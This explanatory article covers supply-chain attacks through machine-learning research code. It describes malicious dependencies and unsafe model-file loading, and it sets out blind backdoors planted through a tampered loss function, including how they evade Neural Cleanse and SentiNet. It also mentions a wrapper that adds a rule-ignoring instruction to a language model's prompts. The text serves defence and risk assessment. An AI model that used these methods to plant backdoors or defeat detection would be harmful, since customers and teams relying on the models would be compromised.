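# Supply-chain attacks through research code in machine learning, and how risk assessment handles them

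## What research code is and how it enters a machine-learning pipeline

Research code is code that researchers write to produce or reproduce a result, such as a set of Python scripts that trains an image classifier and regenerates the accuracy figures in a paper. Researchers usually release it with the paper and seldom maintain it as a product afterwards. Machine-learning teams in companies and universities run it because the authors' repository (the files and their history of changes, published on a site such as GitHub) is often the only working version of a new method. Anyone who runs the code relies on the authors and on everyone whose software the authors used.

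A supply-chain attack exploits that reliance by reaching its victim through a component that the victim obtains from someone else. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, describes such attacks in terms of commercial software: an intruder gets into a vendor's network and plants malicious code before the vendor sends the product to customers, as in the attack on SolarWinds' Orion software. Research code rarely has a vendor, but an attacker may compromise one of its dependencies, the software packages that it needs and that an installer usually downloads automatically. A script that imports PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, depends on PyTorch and on PyTorch's own dependencies. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) describes an attack on people who installed PyTorch's nightly test build on Linux between 25 and 30 December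 2022. The attacker left PyTorch's own source code untouched but replaced one of its dependencies with a package that searched users' machines for sensitive information and sent it out.

Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, crawled about 3,500 repositories linked from papers at the three big machine-learning conferences of 2024 (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS). Around 90% contained Python, and about 80% of the authors had not packaged their code so that others could install it as a library. At ICML, 95% of repositories had a readme file, but the two usual files for listing dependencies had a combined share of only 39.2%. The crawl covered only the top folder of each repository, and authors can list dependencies elsewhere, so the share of repositories that list them is probably higher. Still, many users have to work out for themselves what to install.

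Research code is also often poorly maintained. Hegewald and Beyer scanned 3,248 research-software projects from all disciplines in April 2025 and found that 63.5% were archived or inactive. They had picked projects that justified some commitment to security, so one-off conference releases are unlikely to be better maintained.

### Pipelines, poisoning and backdoors

A research artifact is the package that authors release with a paper. It may contain code, data, scripts and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines the term more broadly, as any digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated.

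A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model, tests it and puts it into use. A small example is a nightly job that gathers new emails, retrains a spam filter and replaces the old filter if the new one scores better. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) divides the work into an experimentation zone, where developers try out designs and settings, and a production zone, where an automated pipeline with fixed operations trains and deploys the model. The production zone is hard to change. Developers have more freedom in the experimentation zone, and research code normally enters there.

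Here, "machine-learning security pipeline" means either a pipeline whose model does security work, such as detecting malware, or one in which people build and test defences for models used for any purpose. A team that adds a published defence to its malware detector has both kinds.

Attackers can change what a model learns through data poisoning or code poisoning. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, for example by uploading doctored files to a public collection that companies use to train their detectors. Code poisoning is tampering with the code that trains or runs the model, for example by adding a line that changes the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the ability to poison code "source code control" in its taxonomy of attacks, and explicitly includes changes to third-party libraries.

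Either route can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In NIST's example, an image classifier gives the attacker's label to any picture containing a small square of white pixels. Such a model can work as well as a clean one on ordinary pictures.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, for instance, assume an attacker who controls part of the training data and wants to plant a backdoor. They exclude supply-chain attacks, so their results don't cover what happens when the code itself is malicious.

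### A team that wants a defence

As a hypothetical example, a team of six maintains a malware classifier. Their model scores files as harmful or harmless, and it learns from samples that customers and public collections supply, so strangers can influence the training data. NIST notes that researchers have demonstrated poisoning attacks on malware classifiers. The team finds a paper on a backdoor defence with good results and a public repository. The defence sets aside training samples that look poisoned and then trains the model to unlearn what it picked up from them.

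A team has to build a defence like this into its machine-learning pipeline. Of the eight defences that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare, six require changes to both data processing and model training. One needs an ensemble of 1,000 models, and another adds 744 lines of custom code and trains two extra models. The defence's code will therefore handle the team's samples and shape the classifier, and an attacker would want the same access.

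The team could write its own version from the paper, but this often fails. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, cite a researcher named Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with a little under two thirds. They add that paper and code quite often differ, and that some details exist only in the code. Someone who knows the paper well may therefore not know what the repository does, and an odd discrepancy between the two is weak evidence of an attack. The team decides to use the repository.

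### From the repository to production

An engineer starts by cloning the repository, which copies its files and history to her machine. Cloning runs git, the version-control tool, under her user account, but normally doesn't run any code from the repository yet. Unless she asks for another version, she gets the current one, which anyone with permission to change the repository may have altered since the paper came out.

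Next she installs the dependencies by passing the repository's requirements.txt file to pip, Python's standard installer. Pip fetches every package listed in the file, then the packages those packages need, usually from a public index. The researchers who wrote the defence didn't write any of these packages and may never have heard of most of the people who did. Some packages run build scripts during installation, and the rest run as soon as a program imports them. In both cases the code has the same access as the engineer to her files, any passwords or keys stored on the machine, and the network. Version numbers in requirements.txt are optional, as Wolter and Veeramacheneni point out. Where they are missing, pip generally picks the newest compatible release, so a colleague who follows the same instructions a month later may run different code.

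The readme then links to pretrained weights, which save her days of training. Some file formats let a weights file carry instructions that execute when a program loads it, again with her access, even though weights look like plain data. Weights can also arrive with a backdoor already in them. Hicsonmez and colleagues observe that when authors provide only a model's parameters, outsiders can hardly find out what data and training method produced them.

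The engineer now runs the training script on her team's own samples. This runs the research code, all its dependencies, and any code borrowed from other projects. Such borrowing is common and concentrated in a few sources. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied the repositories behind papers at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that the most acknowledged 20% of source repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. A malicious change to one of those few could therefore reach many projects. On the engineer's machine, the script can do everything the installer could, and its job also requires it to read the training samples with their labels and write the model.

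The team likes the results, so a second engineer copies the filtering function and the modified training loop into the team's own codebase. The borrowed code now has more access than before, though he installs nothing new and may feel that the risky part is over. It runs at every retraining, under the production pipeline's account, and its output goes to customers. The team's records list a colleague as the person who added it. The link to the original is also gone. Wolter and Veeramacheneni warn that somebody has to fix a bug in copied code by hand in every copy, and the same is true of removing a malicious line. Careful teams can do this kind of copying too. Rani (2026) notes in *Beyond Reproducibility*, an analysis of 1,388 artifacts from security conferences, that people frequently reuse or adapt parts of research artifacts in real systems.

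### What an artifact badge certifies

Suppose the paper on the defence carries a badge from a conference's artifact evaluation, in which a committee examines what the authors released. It is tempting to take the badge as a sign that somebody has vetted the code. The criteria are narrower than that. USENIX Security's *Badges*, the rules of a leading security conference, define three:

| Badge | What the committee checks |
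|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The public can retrieve the artifact from a permanent archive. |
| Artifacts Functional | The artifact has adequate documentation, includes the key components, and runs. |
| Results Reproduced | The committee can obtain the paper's main results with it, within a tolerance. |

The first badge does not require an artifact to be functional, correct or documented. Reviewers who award the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium's version have not necessarily checked that the code executes, according to the symposium's 2025 rules on secartifacts, a website for artifact evaluation at security conferences. USENIX Security made the availability check a condition of acceptance for its 2026 edition and left the other two checks optional. Of the 114 artifacts evaluated for the 2026 NDSS symposium, 112 earned the first badge, 97 the second and 70 the third, according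 to secartifacts' *Results*.

No badge in this scheme covers security. Rani says that artifact evaluation gives no security guarantee, but suspects that a conference's reputation still makes the code seem more trustworthy. The nearest thing to a security question in USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* is a box that authors tick if their artifact performs malicious or destructive operations by design. The box protects evaluators when honest authors submit malware for study. It doesn't stop a malicious author, who would leave it empty, or an attacker who had tampered with a dependency and would never see the form.

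Even for the strictest badge, evaluators test only whether the code performs as claimed in the paper. Code that also copies a password file would pass unless an evaluator happened to notice. Evaluators are less likely to notice under the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process*, because code artifacts normally run on public research infrastructure, where there should be few secrets worth stealing.

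The engineer cloned the code from GitHub, so she may not have the copy the committee saw. Both conferences require a permanent archived copy, and USENIX Security does not accept GitHub for this purpose. The IEEE symposium also lets authors list a GitHub page for possible later updates. Her copy may match the archived one or differ from it by two years of changes.

Dependencies change too, even when the artifact itself does not. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports on three researchers who tried to reuse 97 artifacts that had earned one of their venue's highest badges. Of the 85 complete artifacts, 62 needed no special hardware or software, and 43 of those ran within an hour. Three had stopped working four months after evaluation. The researchers were measuring convenience, but the finding also matters for security, because someone who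 repairs an old artifact by installing newer packages is running a combination that no evaluator tried.

A badge is still decent evidence that the defence worked around the time of publication, and the team can compare the GitHub version with the fixed, archived copy.

### Two kinds of harm

Hostile code can hurt the team in two ways. It can compromise the machine, using the engineer's access to steal files and credentials, change other programs or move on to other systems. The PyTorch incident was of this kind. It can also corrupt the model, so that the classifier learns something the team never intended, such as classifying any malware that contains a certain string of bytes as safe.

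An attacker can steal data from a machine during installation, before any training starts, but has to get the data out, usually over the network. Corrupting the model requires only the access that a training script legitimately has, so even a computer with no network connection and no secrets on it can produce a backdoored classifier. Every customer who receives the model file then receives the backdoor, and deleting the repository afterwards does not remove it from the model.

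In a single attack, a malicious package might steal an engineer's credentials for the team's codebase, and the attacker might then use them to edit the training loop.

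## How code from a repository can compromise the machine that runs it

Any code that the malware team's engineer runs can access the same files, passwords and network that she can. The Python virtual environments that many developers create for each project do not reduce this access. Cisco Talos, a security research group, points out that a virtual environment separates packages and their versions but shares files and the network with the rest of the machine.

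A developer's machine is a good target because developers often hold keys to code repositories, build systems and cloud accounts. Sophos, a security company, describes an attack in which a malicious extension for a code editor collected access tokens from one GitHub employee's machine. The attackers used the stolen credentials to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories.

Code from a repository can gain control at six moments. In the first five, it normally has the user's access. In the sixth, a build job, it has whatever access the job's owner gave it.

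| Moment | What the user does | What runs | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Installs a package with pip | The package's build script, if it has one | Possibly nothing |
| Python start-up | Starts any Python program | Start-up files that a package or an attacker added earlier | The start-up files |
| Import | Runs a script that uses the package | The package's initialisation code | The package's files |
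| Loading a model file | Opens downloaded weights | Instructions stored in the file | The model file |
| Loading a model with custom code | Loads a model and permits remote code | Python files from the model's repository | Downloaded copies of those files |
| Automated build job | Pushes or accepts a change | The job's commands and everything they install | A log |

The last column covers only what the mechanism itself leaves. Malware can add files of its own or delete its traces.

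### Installation, start-up and import

Python packages come as wheels, which pip only has to unpack, or as source distributions, which pip has to build on the user's machine. If a source distribution contains a file named setup.py, pip runs that file. Cisco Talos warns that this can happen even when the user only downloads the package. Malicious code in setup.py runs once, and someone who inspects the installed package later may find no trace of it. In January 2026 a package named researchpoc appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public index that pip uses by default. According to GCVE's *mal-2026-504* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, it replaced the normal install command with malicious code and sent out environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. The package was labelled a research demonstration, but its code was too obscure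 for anyone to confirm that.

Python also reads certain files every time it starts. Files ending in .pth normally tell it where to look for packages, but they can also contain a line of code, which runs whenever anyone uses Python in that environment, even for an unrelated project. Wheels can install these files too, so refusing source distributions doesn't prevent this. Cisco Talos installed a test package that used a similar start-up file, then asked pip for a list of installed packages. Because pip is a Python program, the command ran the test code. An engineer who looks for a bad package this way may therefore run its code again. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in which attackers used a .pth file.

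Python runs a package's initialisation file when a program imports it, even if the program never calls any of the package's functions. PyPI (2024) investigated a package called aiocpa and found a large block of disguised code that ran on import.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) explain in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* that all the packages in a Python program share its memory, so any of them can read and change the variables and functions of the others. A package meant only to draw progress bars could read the team's malware samples while the program has them in memory. Machine-learning packages also tend to depend on many others. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's library of models, compared with 14 for requests, a common package for fetching web pages. Their counts appear to include packages that only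 a library's developers need, so an ordinary installation may install fewer.

Code imported under one package's name can also come from a different package. Cisco Talos showed that a package can put its files in another package's folder, and used a package with another name to replace a function in pandas, a popular library for handling tables.

### The PyTorch incident of December 2022

PyTorch publishes its nightly test build on its own package index. In December 2022, the Linux version depended on a package from that index called torchtriton. Someone else uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI.

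When users installed the PyTorch nightly build, pip checked both PyPI and PyTorch's own index and found a package named torchtriton on each. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) explains that pip gave priority to PyPI, so it installed the attacker's package. In this kind of attack, called dependency confusion, the installer fetches an attacker's package because it has the same name as one that the user wants from elsewhere. The attacker didn't need access to PyTorch's code, its index or anybody's password.

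PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December and published a warning the next day. By its account, the malicious program ran only when something imported the triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. Some people who installed the nightly build therefore had the malware on their disks but never ran it.

When the malicious code ran, it collected the user's name, the machine's name, the environment variables and the list of accounts on the system. It also read up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, as well as the folder holding the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers and code repositories. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, but SSH keys are much smaller. It sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that find the address for a domain name.

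According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. People whose keys had been copied from their machines could not check this, so the sensible course was to replace the keys.

PyTorch told users to uninstall the package and clear pip's cache, which could otherwise supply the same file again. It withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency, and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. Stable releases were unaffected. If a research repository's instructions add a second package index, an engineer should check whether a stranger could publish packages with the same names on PyPI.

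### ChocoPoC: clean code with malicious dependencies

An attack that came to light in June 2026 used installation, import and start-up together. It targeted people who study software vulnerabilities. They often work from proof-of-concept (PoC) exploits, which are short programs that show a vulnerability is real.

YesWeHack's *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), which the bug-bounty company wrote with the security firm Sekoia, describes how its staff found the campaign. On 25 June a GitHub user suggested two PoCs to them for a flaw in a plug-in for Joomla, a system for building websites. They reviewed the code, its authors and every dependency before running anything. The second PoC required an unfamiliar package called frint. Frint was new, and the repository's owner had opened his GitHub account only two weeks earlier. Frint required skytext, another recent package, which supposedly coloured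 terminal text and came only in compiled form. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, detected nothing, but the staff took the compiled file apart and found malware.

Anyone who followed the instructions installed both packages along with the exploit's other requirements. When they ran the exploit, Python loaded skytext's compiled library. The library acted only when it was running as part of the exploit, so a test of skytext on its own showed nothing unusual. On a victim's machine, it added Python start-up files that ran it again in later sessions. It then downloaded ChocoPoC, a remote access trojan (a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer). ChocoPoC could run any command. It collected text files, the user's command history, and saved passwords and cookies from four browsers. It received instructions through Mapbox, a legitimate mapping service.

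The attacker listed a malicious package in requirements.txt. YesWeHack calls this method dependency confusion, although, unlike in the PyTorch case, no package names clashed.

The investigators found seven of these repositories. Three, from November and December 2025, used an earlier pair of malicious packages and offered exploits for FortiWeb (a web firewall) and for the vulnerabilities nicknamed React2Shell and MongoBleed. The other four, from the spring and summer of 2026, covered Palo Alto Networks' PAN-OS, Ivanti Sentry, Check Point's VPN and the Joomla plug-in. YesWeHack is highly confident that one attacker ran both waves, because the malware in each shares unusual details. The attacker appears to have used email addresses and accounts stolen from people, two of them apparently students.

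PyPI recorded roughly 2,400 downloads of skytext, mostly on Linux. The number of victims is unclear, since one person can download a package several times and automated systems also download packages. But downloads rose when new vulnerabilities became public, as one would expect if researchers were fetching the exploits. They also rose on 5 May, several weeks before the first known repository that used skytext appeared, so there were probably other repositories that nobody has found.

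*The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026), a warning from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre that serves Texas universities, notes that one analyst's infected laptop can expose passwords, VPN settings and internal documents for a whole campus network. The malware also spread through other people's software when one of the MongoBleed exploits ended up inside MDUT Extend, a Chinese tool for testing database security, whose users could receive it without visiting the original repository.

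The attack did not target machine-learning teams, but a research repository usually also contains a working script and a list of packages. An engineer could read every line of the script and still miss an attack like this one. Because the exploits worked, a successful run would have reassured her.

### Model files that run code

Serialization converts an object in a program's memory into a file from which a program can rebuild it later. This is simple for a table of numbers, but a complete model also has a structure, which in Python may include functions that its developer wrote. Python's standard serialization tool, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include function calls. Pickle carries out the instructions as it reads the file, so an attacker's code can run before the engineer has given the model any input.

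Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared how five widely used frameworks save and load models. Their findings on the main formats come down to this:

| Format or setting | What loading involves |
|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives joblib and cloudpickle | Can run any code, by design |
| PyTorch with weights_only=False | Uses pickle without restrictions |
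| TensorFlow SavedModel | Can run any code, by design |
| PyTorch with weights_only=True | Accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values |
| XGBoost's JSON format | Contains no executable code |
| ONNX | Rebuilds the model from a limited set of operations |
| Keras with safe_mode=True; Skops | Rebuilds a whole model, with checks on its contents |

Safer formats store less information. Safetensors, another common choice, stores only arrays of numbers and descriptive text, so the user needs separate code that defines the model. If that code comes from the same repository as the weights, she still has to trust its authors. ONNX includes the model's structure but limits what the model can do, and scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, recommends ONNX only for running finished models.

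Keras and Skops (a library for saving scikit-learn models) are meant to store a complete model in one file and protect users against malicious files. Both use JSON, a plain text format, instead of pickle, but Digregorio and colleagues found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in each library, all of which let a model file run arbitrary code. Although JSON can't execute anything by itself, these files name the Python objects that the loader should create, and the loaders didn't check the names well enough. Keras limited the permitted names after the first report, but the researchers got around the limit using Keras's own functions. They also found that Keras ignored safe_mode=True without warning when it opened a file in its older HDF5 format.

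The maintainers have fixed all six. During the disclosures, Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe_mode as a security boundary, and that "models are code". It added that it wasn't speaking for the Keras developers, who later fixed the HDF5 problem.

With permission from Hugging Face, the largest public site for models, the researchers then uploaded their demonstration files there to see whether the site's scanners would catch them. Two malicious Skops files received the label "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format. A "Safe" label may therefore mean only that no scanner could read the file. Some harmless Keras models also received the label "Unsafe".

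Users tend to trust labels such as safe_mode. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models. When the researchers switched safe_mode on in an example, average comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and may not be typical.

The fixes protect only people who install them, and research code often requires old versions. If the malware team installs the exact version of Keras that the authors used in 2023, it also gets that version's flaws. Many people seem to be using old versions. After Keras released its first fix, several versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

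### Models that bring their own code

Some models need Python code that Hugging Face's transformers library doesn't include. The library can download this code from the model's online repository and run it if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. An engineer may see only a line that loads a model by name, but that line downloads Python files to her machine and runs them under her account. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't prevent this, because the code arrives in separate files.

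The option is supposed to make the user decide whether to accept remote code. However, Gao and colleagues note that developers often switch it on in their scripts, so whoever runs a research script may accept the code without knowing there was a choice. As with cloning, the library fetches the current version unless the script specifies another.

According to Digregorio and colleagues, a single PyTorch Hub command downloads a GitHub repository and runs its loading code, with no automatic security scan. In both cases, the engineer can't review everything that will run by reading the repository she cloned, because some of that code is stored elsewhere.

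### Build jobs and outside contributions

Many projects use a service such as GitHub Actions to build and test their software automatically. A file in the repository lists the commands, and the service runs them when somebody changes the code or, in some set-ups, proposes a change. These jobs install packages, import them and load models, so they can trigger everything described above without anyone watching. They may also hold credentials that no developer has on their laptop, such as the key for publishing a new release. The service usually keeps a log but discards the temporary machine, along with any files an investigator might need.

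Mistakes in these set-ups are common. UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* reports the same misconfiguration in thousands of repositories, largely because developers copied templates without fully understanding who the templates gave access to. An attacker could use it to steal cloud credentials or tamper with a release. Large machine-learning projects have had similar weaknesses. Smith and Ingram describe errors in TensorFlow's build jobs that would have let an attacker take over build machines and publish malicious releases, though they don't describe an actual attack.

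Once the second engineer copies the defence into the malware team's codebase, the team's own build jobs install the defence's dependencies and run its code after every change. If those jobs also have access to the key for publishing the classifier, a malicious dependency can steal the key.

An attacker can also submit malicious code to a project. On GitHub, outsiders suggest changes through pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. *GitHub Removes Malicious Pull Requests Targeting Open Source Repositories* (Gooding, 2024) describes one that Exo Labs, an AI start-up, received in November 2024. It was presented as clarifying a software requirement for DeepSeek models. The first change was reasonable, but another added a disguised line to models.py. A collaborator on the project noticed the line, which would have downloaded more code from a website and could have given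 an attacker control of users' machines.

Exo Labs examined the malicious pull request before anyone merged it, so the change never reached its users. TechRadar's *GitHub projects are being targeted with malicious action* reports that there was nothing at the web address, and that the attacker, who impersonated a security researcher, may have been trying to frame that researcher. GitHub removed 27 malicious pull requests in all.

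The attempt was crude, and code review caught it. But Exo Labs' co-founder Alex Cheema told Gooding's readers that he could imagine a busy developer approving it, since the title and the first change looked fine. The malware team doesn't know how carefully anyone reviews the changes that strangers propose to the code for its chosen defence, or whether anyone still does.

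## How tampered training code changes the model

The attacks in the previous section stole files or took control of machines. An attacker can also corrupt the malware team's classifier with a change to the training loop that opens no files, starts no programs and contacts no servers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed how to plant a backdoor this way. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker still has to know the task, the likely model designs and the general type of data. For example, a white pixel makes a poor trigger in photographs of the Arctic because white pixels are already common in them.

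### A malicious loss function

Training works through the data in small batches. For each batch, the model makes predictions and the loss function turns its errors into a single number. The framework then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which changes to the model's weights would increase the loss fastest, and a program called the optimiser moves the weights the opposite way. In a blind attack, only the loss function is malicious. For each batch it attacks, it takes four steps:

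1. It calculates the ordinary loss, as an honest loss function would.
2. It copies the batch, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the labels that the attacker wants.
3. It runs the model on the copies and calculates a second loss from the results.
4. It combines the losses and returns one number to the training loop.

The combination is a weighted sum:

total loss = a₀ × main loss + a₁ × backdoor loss + a₂ × evasion loss

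The main loss is low when the model does its intended task well. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to inputs that contain the trigger. An optional evasion loss is low when the model passes a particular defence's checks. The optimiser itself is unaltered, but it minimises whatever loss it receives, so it trains the model to do all of these things at once.

In the malware team's case, the loss function could insert a chosen string of bytes into copies of malware samples and label the copies harmless. The copies would exist only in memory, so the stored training data would be unchanged.

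Loss functions are a good place to hide malicious code because large projects contain many specialised ones and test them lightly. In 2020, the tests in three popular PyTorch projects checked the shape of the loss (such as whether it was a single number) but not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote a malicious change to Hugging Face's transformers library that passed all of the library's tests. They add that someone inspecting the code can find such a backdoor.

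### Balancing the goals

The attacker has to choose the coefficients a₀, a₁ and a₂. If a₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its intended task and somebody notices. Good values depend on the data and the model, which a blind attacker can't see, so the attack code calculates the coefficients during training. It computes a separate gradient for each loss, then chooses non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible.

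A small invented example shows why this works. Suppose that a model has only two weights, that the gradient of the main loss is (2, 0) and that the gradient of the backdoor loss is (0, 1). The combined gradient is then (2a₀, a₁). Since a₁ = 1 − a₀, its squared length is

4a₀² + (1 − a₀)²

The slope of this expression is 10a₀ − 2, which is zero when a₀ = 0.2. So the main loss gets a coefficient of 0.2, the backdoor loss gets 0.8, and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8). The loss with the larger gradient gets the smaller coefficient. A small step against the combined gradient then reduces both losses by the same amount. With equal coefficients of 0.5, the main loss would fall four times as fast as the backdoor loss. As training changes the gradients, the code can recalculate the coefficients without the attacker's help.

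The automatic method may matter less in practice than this suggests, because a crude version of the attack would probably have succeeded too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the method with fixed, equal coefficients on a model with two backdoors. Accuracy on the official task was 96.0% with the automatic method and 94.5% with fixed coefficients, and the backdoors worked at least 93% of the time in both cases. The paper's text gives the accuracy gain as at least 3%, but the figures in its table differ by about 1.6 points.

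### What the backdoored models did

The experiments covered image and text models. Each pair of figures in the table shows the accuracy of a clean model, followed by that of a backdoored model.

| Official task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Official accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Pattern of 9 pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
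| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% or 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

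Someone who checked only the official accuracy would have had no reason to suspect any of these models. The face counter is the weakest result, but its backdoor made the model perform a different and more intrusive task. The attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger for the film-review model, because anyone who mentions Ed Wood in a review sets it off. A malware classifier could similarly be triggered by text that one software company puts in all its programs, though the paper did not test malware.

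The attack slows training. Each attacked batch needs an extra pass through the model to get predictions, and two more passes to calculate the gradients that determine the coefficients. The code can save time by reusing coefficients or by waiting until the model has nearly finished learning, which it can detect when the loss curve flattens. In the film-review experiment, a reduced version attacked only 10% of batches and replaced half the inputs in each, which kept the batches the same size. To notice the remaining delay, the malware team would have to know how long training takes without the attack on its own hardware and with its own settings, but it has never run an untampered version of this code.

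### Defences against backdoors, and a check on the code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tried their attack against three existing defences, using the pixel pattern and the "hen" label.

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give every image the same label, because an unusually small patch suggests a planted trigger. The attack code ran the same search during training and taught the model to answer correctly even when images contained the patches the search found. Neural Cleanse then found a larger patch in the backdoored model than in a clean one. Official accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

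SentiNet searches for the part of an image that most influences the model's answer. Here the evasion loss penalised the model for concentrating on the trigger, and SentiNet missed it. The evasion loss lowered the model's performance by 0.3 points.

Gradient shaping limits the influence of unusual training samples and adds noise to the gradients. It relies on poisoned samples being rare, but the malicious loss function puts the trigger into every batch. The backdoor worked 99% of the time even at settings strong enough to stop an attacker who had poisoned 1% of the training data.

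The paper claims that a blind attack can evade any known defence, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one trigger and one defence of each type, all from 2020 or earlier. But any defence that looks for poisoned samples in the training set is likely to struggle, because this attack puts none there. The malware team's chosen defence sets aside suspicious samples before training, and a malicious loss function would create its poisoned copies after that step. Many studies of such defences leave out this case.

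Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead proposed checking the computational graph, the framework's record of the operations that led from the input to the loss. The attack's extra pass through the model adds operations to this graph. An expert would build the graph from code known to be free of tampering and sign it. The training program would then compare its own graph with the signed one at every step, because the attack can work even if it runs in only some steps. The researchers built a prototype and knew of no efficient way to evade the check.

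The check assumes that the attacker controls only the loss function. It also needs a trustworthy original, but a team that has just downloaded an unfamiliar defence has no signed graph to use as one.

### Dependencies that interfere from outside

An attacker can also corrupt a model without touching the training code. Python packages share memory, so one package can replace another's functions. Gao and colleagues applied this to machine learning. Their attacks avoid the system commands and network traffic that security tools usually look for, and change only how the model behaves.

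In one example, a tampered dependency changes how images are shrunk. Many pipelines shrink images before classifying them, and with some shrinking methods an attacker can prepare an image that looks like something else once it is small. A developer can prevent this by choosing a method that averages all the pixels in an area, but the dependency makes the name of that safe method refer to an unsafe one. The developer's own code still names the safe method, so a reviewer who reads it will find nothing wrong.

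In another example, the malicious package disables a defence against people who try to copy a model by sending it many queries. They often choose inputs close to the boundary between two classes, and some services block users who do this. The package replaces the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities. The new function exaggerates the lead of the top class, so the queries no longer seem close to a boundary, but the predicted labels stay the same.

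A package can also put a wrapper around a finished model, replacing its prediction function with one that calls the original but returns a different answer if a few chosen pixels have specific values. For a language model, the wrapper can add to every prompt a sentence telling the model to ignore its rules when a user mentions a secret word. For an image generator, it can hide the model's weights in the pictures. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels can carry 24 kilobytes in the least significant bits of its colour values.

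In all these cases the weights file is unchanged, so comparing it with a trusted copy finds nothing. If the malware team had such a wrapper, removing the package would help, but retraining the classifier would not. Customers who ran the model file with clean software would be safe, whereas a backdoor in the weights would still affect them.

Gao and colleagues published short pieces of code to show that these attacks are possible, but did not measure how much robustness a model loses under them. Some of the code would not work as printed. The wrapper, for instance, compares five pixel positions with four values. Python ordinarily lets one package replace another's functions, so a competent attacker could almost certainly make the examples work. Their success rate against a real service is unknown.

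For the empirical part of the paper, the researchers collected 549,635 issues and pull requests from 50 popular deep-learning projects on GitHub and used two language models to find those in which developers mentioned protection against supply-chain attacks. Two people checked a sample of 200 and found that the method caught nearly all the relevant discussions, but about a fifth of those it selected were irrelevant.

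Such discussions were rare in the frameworks that everyone else depends on, making up 1.4% of the total for PyTorch, 1.8% for TensorFlow and 0.9% for Keras. Pinning dependencies to exact versions was the most common topic, with at least ten discussions in 21 of the 50 projects, but developers mostly wanted it to keep their results the same. Only six projects had at least ten discussions about sandboxing, and only two had that many about a process for vetting code. Fifty popular Linux projects showed a similar pattern.

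The number of discussions is a rough measure of awareness, since a project with good rules may have little to discuss. Responses to specific proposals are more informative. PyTorch accepted 64% of the security-related pull requests it closed, compared with 84% for transformers. Two proposals would have made PyTorch's dependencies optional to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, but the maintainers saw too little value in them.

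### Training code that reveals who is in the data

Tampered code can also make a model leak its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a particular record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, confirming that a person's record was in the training set would reveal that the person has had cancer.

Membership inference attacks exploit models' tendency to be more confident about examples they have seen, but the difference is often too small to be reliable. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) made this difference much larger by changing the training code. They assume that the victim trains the model in a secure environment, where the code can't send anything out, and that the attacker can only query the finished model.

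For every training image, the malicious code calculates a hash (a short value that is different for practically every file) and uses it to generate a second image of random noise. It then trains the model on both images. Noise has no features to learn from, so the model has to memorise it. An attacker can later test whether a certain image was in the training set by calculating its hash, generating the same noise and submitting that to the model. If the model recognises the noise, the original image was in the training set.

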